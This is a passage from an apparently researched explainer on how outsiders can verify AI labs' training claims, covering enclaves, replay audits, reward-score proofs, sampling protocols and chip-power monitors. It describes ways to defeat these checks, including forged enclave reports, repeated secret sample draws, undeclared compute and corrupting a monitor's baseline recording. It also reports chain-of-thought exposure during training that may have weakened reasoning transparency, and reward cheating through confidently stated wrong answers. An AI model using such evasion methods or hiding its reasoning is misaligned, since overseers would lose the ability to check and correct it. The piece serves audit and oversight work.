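Here h is the hash function, D the dataset, A the model's design, T the training settings and M the trained model. The auditor sees the hashes but not the data or weights.

Two safeguards make it harder for the lab to slip in other data. The program hashes each file as it reads it into protected memory and trains on that same copy, so the lab can't swap the file between hashing and training. The enclave can open only the files on a list included in its measurement. An auditor who has checked the list and the program knows which data could have entered the run.

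Separate reports can form a chain because they refer to the same hashes. One enclave might report the share of women in dataset D, another might report that model M was trained on D, and a third might report that M gave a particular answer. Such a chain could cover all four links in the medical example, except for facts that no chip can check, such as whether the doctors did the work themselves. Duddu and colleagues cover those facts with certificates from an outside body that the auditor trusts.

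### Which systems attest training?

Several other projects use enclaves to make claims about AI models, but mostly about finished ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which checks both fine-tuning and the resulting model's answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to run safety tests and then show users that they are talking to the tested model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

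| System | What it attests | Largest model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator (Duddu and colleagues) | Training, test results and single answers | 14.7 million weights | At most 0.32% more time than training in an enclave without it |
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | Fine-tuning and single answers | 14 billion weights | 11–36% more training time for two language models |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Test results and single answers | 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits | About 48 times the price per token of an ordinary GPU |
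| OpenMined's trial (Trask and colleagues) | Test results | GPT-2 | 28 minutes for a test on five rows of data |

Laminator's overhead looks tiny because it excludes the largest slowdown, which comes from running inside an enclave at all. Its tests used an ordinary processor instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) labs use to train large models, and a text classifier with only 2 million weights took 59 hours to train. When Jin and colleagues trained an image model entirely inside an enclave, it took 31 times as long as ordinary training.

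Signing a single answer is also relatively slow. For Laminator's small models, the signed report added between 40% and about 4,000% to the time for one answer. To reduce this overhead, Laminator had the chip certify a single signing key, which the program then used to sign every answer. Based on its measured times, the overhead fell to between 17% and 117%.

### Checking the run afterwards

AFTUNE avoids the slowdown by training outside the enclave. A company fine-tunes a customer's model on ordinary GPUs and divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. It hashes the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks to check. An enclave on the company's premises loads each one, confirms that the stored numbers match the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports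 whether the results agree.

This is a replay audit in which the enclave takes the auditor's place. The customer never sees the weights or checkpoints, which removes one of the main objections to replay. A block can also fit in an enclave that is too small for the whole model. In this design, the customer supplies the training data. A lab that trained its own model would also need the enclave to keep the data secret, which seems possible in principle.

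The chance of catching a cheat depends heavily on what the company did. Jin and colleagues calculated it for a short run on 2,048 examples with an 8-billion-weight model:

- If the company skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would expose it 87% of the time.
- If it replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking 20% of the blocks at random would expose it only 36% of the time. Half as many checks, all on the blocks where data enter the model, would raise this to 98%.
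- If it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of all the blocks would expose it only 50% of the time.

These figures assume that a false block always fails its check. Like other forms of replay, AFTUNE has to tolerate small rounding differences. In the team's tests, altering the weights during training changed the model's behaviour only when the alterations were far larger than the rounding errors. Checks on the model's answers were less secure, because in the low-precision bfloat16 format some harmful changes were no larger than the rounding errors. The team recommends higher precision for these checks.

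Storage may limit longer runs. AFTUNE stored 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 examples on the two language models. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons of similar length would need about 6 to 15 terabytes.

### Attesting tests and answers

An enclave can let two parties test a model without trusting each other. In the scheme from Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave creates an encryption key and issues a signed report proving that the key belongs to it. The lab encrypts its weights with this key and sends them to the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring program. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall score, and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the program and the questions. Since the lab never sees the questions, it can't train on them.

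The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure is only 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that matches its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Memory limits also forced the team to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

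OpenMined's trial used a GPU enclave, so speed was less of a problem. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. Neither side put secrets in the shared plan. A researcher developed the test on made-up data, both organisations read and signed the code, and the enclave then ran it on the real files. The trial took 28 minutes, of which transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone involved was on the same call. The participants could also see the model's design, which a lab might want to hide.

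Neither project produces evidence about training. An attested score is useful for claims about data only if a separate report, like those Laminator produces, shows where the model with that hash came from.

### Training on many chips

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside enclaves. GPUs that train a model together exchange gradients at every step, and under confidential computing they must encrypt this traffic. Confidential computing therefore slows training more than it slows running a finished model.

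Early estimates of the slowdown were discouraging. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that protected training on four GPUs would take 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 figure to about 3. NVIDIA had not released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so the team had to imitate it with their own encryption programs.

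The overhead is much lower on newer hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on a single machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, with the protection on and then off. With it on, training took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion weights and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion. Using 8-bit numbers for the first model raised the overhead to 24%, because the calculations became faster while the encrypted traffic did not. The overhead for running finished models was 1% to 3% when the software was well configured, but 30% to 40% when it was not.

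Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured the speed of the protection but did not test whether it was secure. They used only one machine, while the largest runs use thousands of chips in many machines. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the direct route that data normally take between a GPU's memory and the network. The data have to pass through the main processor instead, over a slower encrypted link, and nobody has published how much this slows a large training run. A new standard called TDISP could make the direct route usable again, but the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet available for the machine Asad and Grunseid tested.

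Memory is another obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for large-scale training, and even for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The eight chips in Asad and Grunseid's machine had a total of about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory. Training needs more memory than running a model because each chip also has to hold gradients and running averages of past updates. At present, enclaves suit fine-tuning and training mid-sized models, but a lab could not use them to vouch for a frontier pre-training run.

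### Trusting the chip's maker

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, says that an auditor who accepts a signed report has to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe, that the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaw, and that the service distributing AMD's certificates supplies genuine ones. An outsider can't confirm most of these. Intel and NVIDIA have equivalent keys, and anyone who could misuse a company's keys could sign a report for any program without owning the chip named in it. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

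Using chips from several makers would reduce reliance on any one maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on different kinds of enclave, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. But the model and the test would then leak if any one of the enclaves were broken. This approach would also be much less practical for training than for testing, because the lab would have to pay for the whole run again on each kind of chip, and rounding differences might leave it with several slightly different models.

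### Attacks on enclaves

Companies developed enclaves mainly to protect a customer's data from the firm that runs the machine. In a training audit, however, the lab has a reason to cheat and may also own the machine, which would give it time, privacy and physical access that an ordinary attacker lacks.

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that can extract secrets from the enclave. Both require physical access, because the attacker must fit a device between the machine's memory and its socket. If the stolen secret is a signing key, the lab could sign false reports. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to a weakness in how current chips encrypt memory, which the makers can fully correct only by changing the hardware. Machines in a well-guarded data centre are harder to attack this way, so a signature is stronger evidence if the lab trained on machines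 that an independent cloud company owns and guards.

Enclave makers have generally excluded physical attacks from the protection they promise. *AMD SEV-SNP* reports that AMD has started to narrow this exclusion. AMD's current internal software checks the memory for one type of tampering when the machine starts, and the signed report records that the check took place. AMD continues to track other physical attacks in its security notices.

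*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) demonstrated an attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips that does not need physical access. Someone with full control of a machine's software could extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, then use it to forge reports that appear to come from a fully updated chip. This defeats the version check in step 5, which is supposed to let auditors exclude chips with known flaws. Shen and Qin reported their findings to AMD before publishing. AMD acknowledged the first of the two weaknesses involved and issued a security brief. An auditor could refuse reports from that generation of chips, but would have had no reason to do so before the attack became known.

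Side-channel attacks infer secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. In a training audit, they matter a great deal if they can reveal a signing key or an auditor's secret test held in the enclave, and less if they only reveal the lab's own data to the lab. Chipmakers have patched against many of these attacks, but some of the features that leak information also make chips faster, so removing them slows the chips down.

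### Does commercial use make the technology safer?

Several companies already offer services based on enclaves. In private inference, the user's software checks the enclave's signed report before sending it an encrypted prompt. Gloria Z argues that an auditor could use almost the same check, so companies that build private AI products for profit are also building tools for oversight. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs, and Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

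Commercial use has also shown how these systems fail. Miller describes two breaches at private inference companies that became known in November 2026. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker used flaws in the software inside the enclave to run malicious code, while the hardware worked as designed.

The second case matters for training audits because a measurement records the software that an enclave loads at the start, so it can remain correct even if an intruder changes what happens later. A lab that knew of such a flaw in its own training program might be able to add an undeclared update and still obtain a valid report. Finding these flaws takes skilled reviewers, who are scarce. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software that Phala, NEAR AI and a third company, Venice, depend on. Four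 volunteer reviews of Venice's service, including one by Miller, missed a weakness that could let an insider read users' answers.

Public failures like this will probably improve the technology, since companies lose customers over them. After the breach, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to AI providers, stopped sending traffic to Phala. But the improvements will come first in running finished models, where customers want them. Fewer customers need proof of how a model was trained, and a company that sells private chat gains little by defending its chips against its own engineers or a foreign intelligence service.

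### Can rival states rely on it?

A treaty between governments would face opponents with far greater resources. A state could have years of physical access to its own data centres and might pressure chip makers within its borders. Gloria Z doubts that governments would accept a system that depended only on chip makers in one country. China, for instance, would have to believe that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA had never given the United States a way to sign false reports. *AViD Workshop 2026* also says that signatures from chips inside an adversary's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state. It says that measurements taken from outside the chips, such as power use, would probably be harder to manipulate in some ways.

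Even with better security, a report covers only one enclave, and the same machine can run a second one the auditor doesn't know about. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If its owner secretly diverted 1% of that capacity, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

Gloria Z nevertheless thinks that most of the security problems are fixable and that years of attacks and repairs could build justified confidence. That seems plausible for a regulator checking a domestic company, especially one that rents its machines. For rival states, enclaves look more useful as one layer among several, because there is no agreement on who holds the makers' keys.

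### Chips built for verification

New hardware could reduce the need to trust the maker. Makers could publish the design of the security parts so that anyone can look for flaws. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two such projects, and companies already use some open designs in products such as Chromebooks. Publishing a design does not show that a factory followed it, so buyers would still need ways to inspect the finished chips. A chip could also derive its key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, so that the maker doesn't have to create the key and could not keep a copy.

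A more drastic proposal is to build a model's weights permanently into a chip, which could then run only that model. Gloria Z considers this possible in theory but unlikely to suit companies that release new models frequently. Such a chip would also prevent training rather than verify it.

If Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of six to ten years is right, none of these chips will reach data centres soon. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers at the May workshop also discussed additions to existing machines. These include enclosures that record any attempt to open them, sensors that detect tampering from changes in a chip's physical properties, and tests that make a chip prove what its memory holds or that its owner has erased that memory.

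## What changes when the data are human or AI feedback?

Most of the checks described so far start from a dataset that the lab can finalize before training begins. Feedback data rarely come in that form, because people or AI models judge answers the model has just written, the lab trains on those judgements, and the updated model writes different answers for the next round. Published methods can check a few steps of this process, but no published system covers the whole path from a rater's judgement to the finished model.

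### From guidelines to a trained model

A lab first writes guidelines or principles for the people or AI models that will judge answers. Their comparisons of these answers train a reward model, whose scores then guide the main model's reinforcement learning (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

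P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

A lab can make claims about every stage, and each calls for different evidence.

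| Stage | Example of a claim | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Raters followed our published principles | The instructions that raters received, with dates |
| Judgements | Licensed doctors made every comparison | Evidence of who did the work |
| Users' conversations | We used only chats that users had allowed us to use | A consent record for each chat |
| Reward model | We trained it on these comparisons alone | A training record or a proof of training |
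| Reinforcement learning | The reward depended only on the final answer | The exact text that the reward process read |

Published claims are usually less specific than these. In a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic states that it uses a combination of methods, including its constitution and human feedback, to train Claude to protect users from harmful content. A reader can't tell from this how much each method contributed or what instructions the raters received.

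Outsiders have long known little about the preference data and reward models used to train language models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) pointed out that finished language models faced heavy scrutiny, while developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Some reward models are now public, but Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

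### Who the raters were

Labs commonly buy human comparisons from data companies, which recruit and manage the raters. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, about $500,000, under which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The two sides use the first weeks to refine what they want, and the lab expects to discard more data from the early batches than from later ones because of poor quality. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

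An invoice therefore shows that a lab bought comparisons, not that it trained on them. Auditors may also need to check vendors' claims. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised companies they had never worked with as customers.

The lab itself may know little about its raters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic later acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. A software flag had also kept the exchanges out of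 the company's usual logs, so its staff had to search the raw transcripts for misuse.

A company could use a Merkle tree to commit to even a record of that size, but the tree would not show who typed the messages or made the choices. Finding that out can conflict with the raters' privacy. To check the claim about doctors, an auditor may want names and licence numbers. Checking a claim that the raters held a balanced range of political views would require even more sensitive information. Removing names does not fully protect raters, because a rare combination of country, language and profession can still identify someone, as can a long series of one person's judgements. Raters and users in the EU can also, in some cases, require a company to erase their personal data, which leaves gaps in the record.

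A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing names, that a registered doctor signed every comparison, but not that the doctor read the answers or made the choice personally instead of leaving it to a colleague or a chatbot.

### What a judgement means

Even when a real doctor did compare two answers, the result can mislead an auditor who doesn't know the doctor's instructions. Suppose one answer gives a precise drug dose and the other advises the patient to see a doctor. A rater told to reward useful detail might choose the first, while a rater told to avoid risk might choose the second. The auditor would need the version of the instructions in force at the time of the comparison and everything the rater saw, including any earlier conversation.

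The stored choice also leaves out much of the rater's judgment. In some early work, raters rated the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced this to a simple choice before training the reward model. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer need not be correct, because raters only pick the better of the answers they are shown. "Doctors preferred this answer" is therefore a weaker claim than "doctors judged this answer to be right". Raters may also favour an answer because it is longer, better formatted or more flattering, and the model can learn to produce such answers.

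An auditor could ask other doctors to repeat some of the comparisons, but even honest doctors sometimes disagree. Suppose two doctors normally make the same choice 75% of the time and the lab has secretly reversed 5% of the choices in its record. Agreement between the auditor's doctors and the record would fall only from 75% to 72.5%. In a sample of 300 comparisons, chance alone often produces a difference that large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fraud, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need about 1,900 repeated comparisons. The auditor would also have to know the normal rate of agreement precisely.

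### When AI models make the judgements

An AI judge's decisions are easier to repeat than a human rater's. If the lab has kept the judge's weights, instructions and settings, an auditor with access to them can rerun it. The lab may refuse that access, since the judge may be a powerful model it has never released.

Outsiders also don't know how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from AI, according to Lambert, and leading labs treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some comparisons involve no judgement. For example, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", and then for a poem without that rule. It can store the first poem as the preferred answer to the full request only because the prompt for that poem included the rule.

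Some training on AI feedback produces no comparisons that an auditor could inspect. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, a teacher model supplies probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Lambert reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash each learned from several specialised teachers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review its own attempts against a list of common bugs and insert hints, and the model then learned from those hints.

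A lab could truthfully state that people made all its comparisons even if AI models supplied most of the feedback at another stage. To trace that feedback to its origin, an auditor would have to find out how the lab trained each judge or teacher model and whose feedback shaped it.

### Training data that do not exist yet

Reinforcement learning adds a problem of timing. In simplified notation, one step is

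yₜ ~ Mₜ(xₜ)  sₜ = R(xₜ, yₜ)  Mₜ₊₁ = Update(Mₜ, xₜ, yₜ, sₜ)

The current model, Mₜ, generates an answer yₜ to the prompt xₜ. The reward model R gives the answer a score sₜ, which training uses to produce the next model, Mₜ₊₁. The lab can commit in advance to the prompts, the reward model and the starting weights, but not to the answers, because each one depends on weights that earlier steps have yet to produce. Choi and colleagues' seed method therefore does not work here, and the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leaves out reinforcement learning.

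The reward model may change as well. Lambert says human comparisons are most useful when they concern answers from the current family of models, so developers collect them in rounds. Meta collected 14 rounds for Llama 2. If a lab retrains its reward model between rounds, an auditor has to establish which version produced each score.

Scores are easier to check when a program can mark the answers, as with many maths and coding problems, because an auditor can rerun the program. INTELLECT-2, a language model released by the company Prime Intellect in 2025, learned mainly from such problems. Outside contributors' computers generated many of the answers, and Prime Intellect could not assume that the contributors were honest. It therefore used a method called TOPLOC, in which each computer sent its answers with a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. A trusted computer then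 ran the same text through the same model and compared the fingerprints, which takes less time than generating the answers.

TOPLOC protected the developer from its contributors. It was not designed to give an outsider evidence about the developer, and the machine that runs the check needs both the text and the weights. The run also did not test the harder case, in which the reward comes from people's preferences.

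### Proving a reward model's score

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, address a narrower question: did a particular reward model really give this score? Their system, which appeared in November 2026, is meant for companies that sell scores as a service. Without a check, such a company could save money by running a smaller model, or attach an old score to a new request. The system works as follows:

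1. The company publishes a commitment to the reward model's weights and registers the number format it will use.
2. For each request, it derives an identifier from several items, including hashes of the prompt and answer and a fresh random number.
3. It runs the reward model in whole-number arithmetic and proves the calculation with sumcheck and lookups, the techniques behind proofs of training.
4. It proves that the weights in the calculation match the published commitment.
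5. The auditor checks the proof, the score and the identifier together, without running the model.

The identifier matters because a valid proof of a calculation can belong to a different request. In a test on two small models, swapping the request, the model's commitment or other details attached to an ordinary proof left the proof valid, but VRMaaS rejected every such swap. On the larger models, it rejected all 13 kinds of tampering tested.

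The team measured the following times with a single NVIDIA A100 chip. Step 4 took about three-quarters of the time in most cases.

| Weights in the reward model | Length of text | Time to prove one score | Time spent on step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 256 tokens | 49.8 s | 37.9 s |
| 1 billion | 1,024 tokens | 94.3 s | 55.4 s |
| 3 billion | 512 tokens | 122.9 s | 94.3 s |
| 8 billion | 512 tokens | 206.1 s | 154.6 s |

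An auditor could check a proof in 1.9 to 5.1 seconds. Liao and colleagues consider these times suitable for audits and payments that can wait. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores, and proving a million of them at 206 seconds each would take about six and a half years on one chip.

The proof covers a whole-number copy of the reward model, and this copy does not always agree with the original. In 200 test comparisons for each model and text length, the two versions gave the same answer the higher score between 93.5% and 99% of the time. Agreement was lowest for the longest texts. For the largest model at 1,024 tokens, the scores differed by 2.3 points on average, and the team's rules would require adjusting that configuration before use.

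The proof starts after the company has turned the text into numbers, so it does not show that those numbers represent the prompt and answer named in the request. The current version also reveals to the auditor some values calculated from the secret weights.

Liao and colleagues state that they do not claim to prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. A lab could reverse every choice its raters made, train a reward model on the reversed choices, and still produce valid proofs of that model's scores. Proofs of fine-tuning might fill part of this gap, but no published system links a rater's judgement to the reward model, then to its scores, and then to the changes those scores made to the main model.

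### What the reward could see

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leave the rest out. Labs therefore make claims about what the reward process could read. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its technical document on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's CoT.

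Anthropic has since had to correct its account of later models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that, in the document for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed an error that exposed the model's reasoning in a small number of training episodes. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a second error, which let the code that calculated the reward read the chain of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, reward models could read it too.

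The second error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was confined to computer use, office work and a small set of science and maths tasks. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning.

By August, Anthropic had found more cases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes its new estimates of the share of episodes in which it had trained on exposed reasoning: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the two reports counted different things. Anthropic added that it had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found others.

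OpenAI made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that AI graders had read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered this after it built an automated detection system and scanned earlier training runs.

Both labs published these errors themselves, and outsiders could not have searched the same records. The cases show that a lab can make a false statement about its reward process in good faith. VRMaaS would not show whether such a statement is true, because it does not prove which text the reward model was given.

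### Does the feedback follow the published principles?

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, but an outsider can't learn from them what instructions the raters received. Lambert writes that because companies keep this work closed, nobody outside can measure whether a model's behaviour matches the specification given to its raters. He describes the tools for auditing this as limited, and says it is unclear how one of them, the Model Spec, translates into data collection.

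Tests on the finished model can't close this gap, because the same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose the published principles say that a model should admit uncertainty, but it presents guesses as fact. The raters may have had different instructions, or may have preferred confident answers despite their instructions. The reward model may also have generalised incorrectly from good comparisons. When Anthropic tested its system for monitoring training, the system caught about 90% of a set of known ways to cheat the reward. It did not reliably catch one that involved stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.

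Training can also depart from the principles even when the dataset matches them. According to thezvi, Anthropic prepared examples in which a model misbehaves and then reports what it has done. The company wanted its new model to learn only the reporting, but a bug gave every turn the same weight in training, so the model learned to misbehave as well. Anthropic noticed and restarted training from a point before the error. An auditor who had read only the examples might have found nothing wrong with them.

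Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for several kinds of problem, including training data that conflict with its constitution. thezvi describes Anthropic's progress towards this and related goals as marginal. The system would compare the data directly with the constitution's principles, but Anthropic would be checking itself unless it also gave an outside auditor access to the logs.

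## What can still be false when every check passes?

The lab with the 100,000 medical comparisons could commit to the data before training, train inside a secure enclave, produce a valid proof of training, and still make a false claim. Spoofed replays and hardware attacks exploit weaknesses in particular methods, but other problems remain even when a method works as intended.

### Genuine files with false labels

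A commitment to a dataset fixes its labels whether or not they are correct. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". It cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. A lab that copied incorrect license labels from such datasets in good faith could prove that every record was marked as free to use, even if some of the writers had never agreed to that.

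Machine-written text presented as human work is a similar problem, because a text file doesn't necessarily show who or what wrote it. For images, *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) offers a test of whether a model was trained on the output of a particular image generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the test correctly classified 98.8% of models, and its few errors were false alarms about models trained on real images. The test is meant for a generator's owner, so it would be little help to an auditor who didn't know which chatbot a contractor's staff might have used.

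Auditors can investigate labels by inspecting a random sample of records, but only if the lab can't choose the sample. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, present a protocol for this called NoCherry:

1. The lab hashes each item with its own salt, signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers.
2. Each server notes when the list arrived. It rejects the list if the random number that will decide the sample is already public or about to be.
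3. A public beacon, which many organisations run jointly, issues a new random number every three seconds. The number issued two rounds after the lab signed its list determines the sample.
4. The lab reveals the selected items, and anyone can check that they are the right ones. If the lab fails to reveal an item, it fails the audit.

The auditor has to trust the beacon and at least one of the servers, but not the lab. The method takes very little computation; committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds.

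A reviewer can miss a bad item even if the draw selects it. For example, someone could read a comparison that a chatbot made and notice nothing wrong. Karamuk and colleagues also acknowledge that, as with any sample, the result does not show that the lab included everything.

### Repeating the draw

A lab could secretly commit to the same data several times and publish only the draw that looked best. If one draw catches the lab with probability *P*, then *g* draws give it at least one clean sample with probability

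1 − *P*^*g*

Karamuk and colleagues calculated the effect for a dataset of 1,000 items with 10 bad ones and a 10% sample. The lab would have a 35% chance of escaping detection with a single draw, and secretly drawing five times would raise this to 88%. Repeating the draw helps the lab much less when the faults are widespread. With 50 bad items, its chance of escape would rise only from 0.45% to 2.2%.

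To prevent this, the auditor names the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. The lab can work out its sample as soon as the random number is public, so it could still abandon a bad draw and blame a server for failing to respond. The auditor therefore asks the servers directly what the lab registered, and fails the lab if it does not produce the matching sample.

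An honest lab can also fail under this rule if a server breaks down. In one test, the software took the beacon's current round from a public relay that often lagged, and only 39 of 70 submissions went through at all three servers. Using a later random number would allow more time. The auditor also has to know who is behind each signing key, since a lab could try again under another identity.

### Harmful data that the lab declared

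A lab can train on poisoned data and still pass every test of whether it followed its record. Xia and colleagues included poisoned data as a control in simulations of their replay audit. The audit detected none of it because the simulated lab had committed to the data and trained on it exactly as declared. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their zero-knowledge proofs.

Finding harmful data requires examining the data itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that a capable AI model could search a dataset for malicious features. They also suggest that inspectors could measure how well an existing model predicts the data, which would help indicate whether the data resembles ordinary training data. Inspectors could also require public datasets to be old enough that using them to smuggle in harmful material would be impractically slow, though this might make the resulting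 model worse. The tests could run on a trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposed for replay, which would also keep the inspectors' model secret from the lab.

An honest dataset can look strange too. Baker and colleagues mention regional variation, unusual uses and new kinds of synthetic data as innocent reasons for this. A strict test would therefore raise false alarms, but a lenient one could miss well-disguised material.

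### Training outside the declared run

Chan and colleagues pointed out that a developer could train on a private dataset first and then train honestly on the declared one. They proposed a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. Choi and colleagues warned that such tests are loose enough for a cheater to exploit. Their method instead derives the starting weights from the committed data.

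Fine-tuning starts from an already trained model, so an auditor can't rely on the starting weights being random. Liu and Sharma give the auditor the complete starting state, and their certificate covers only the updates made after that point. A claim about everything a fine-tuned model learned from would also need evidence about the original model.

A lab could also train a model on other chips. To rule this out, inspectors try to match all of the lab's computing power to declared work. Baker and colleagues describe one method, which counts the hours that chips were active and compares them with

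chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and it can range from below 1% to about 90%. Suppose a lab declares 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations on chips that can each perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At an estimated 40% utilisation, this work would take 1.25 million chip-hours. If the lab achieved 50%, it needed only 1 million and could have used the other 250,000 for an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a high estimate of utilisation. But if the estimate is too high, an honest lab with less efficient software will be unable to account for all its chip-hours.

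The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. Inspectors could confirm this by replaying it on a trusted cluster, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the need for access to the lab's code a major downside.

Sensors could provide evidence that does not come from the lab's records. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that a GPU drew while idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson then fitted a monitor to recordings of the two permitted activities, idling and running a model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

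The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is a weak basis for an estimate. The experiment also treated all training as prohibited, so it doesn't show that a monitor could tell a declared training run from an undeclared one.

Kimpson found that an operator could manipulate the monitor by corrupting the recording used to teach it what permitted work looks like. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. An incomplete recording is easier to notice. When Kimpson left the idle periods out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the declared idle time. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording or make it themselves.

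None of these methods covers chips that inspectors don't monitor. Shavit noted that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and that some would have to be exempt until inspectors could reliably recognise large training runs. Many chips already sold also lacked the necessary security features. For the chips that inspectors could monitor, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days, if 10 million chips were in use. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

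### A different model in service

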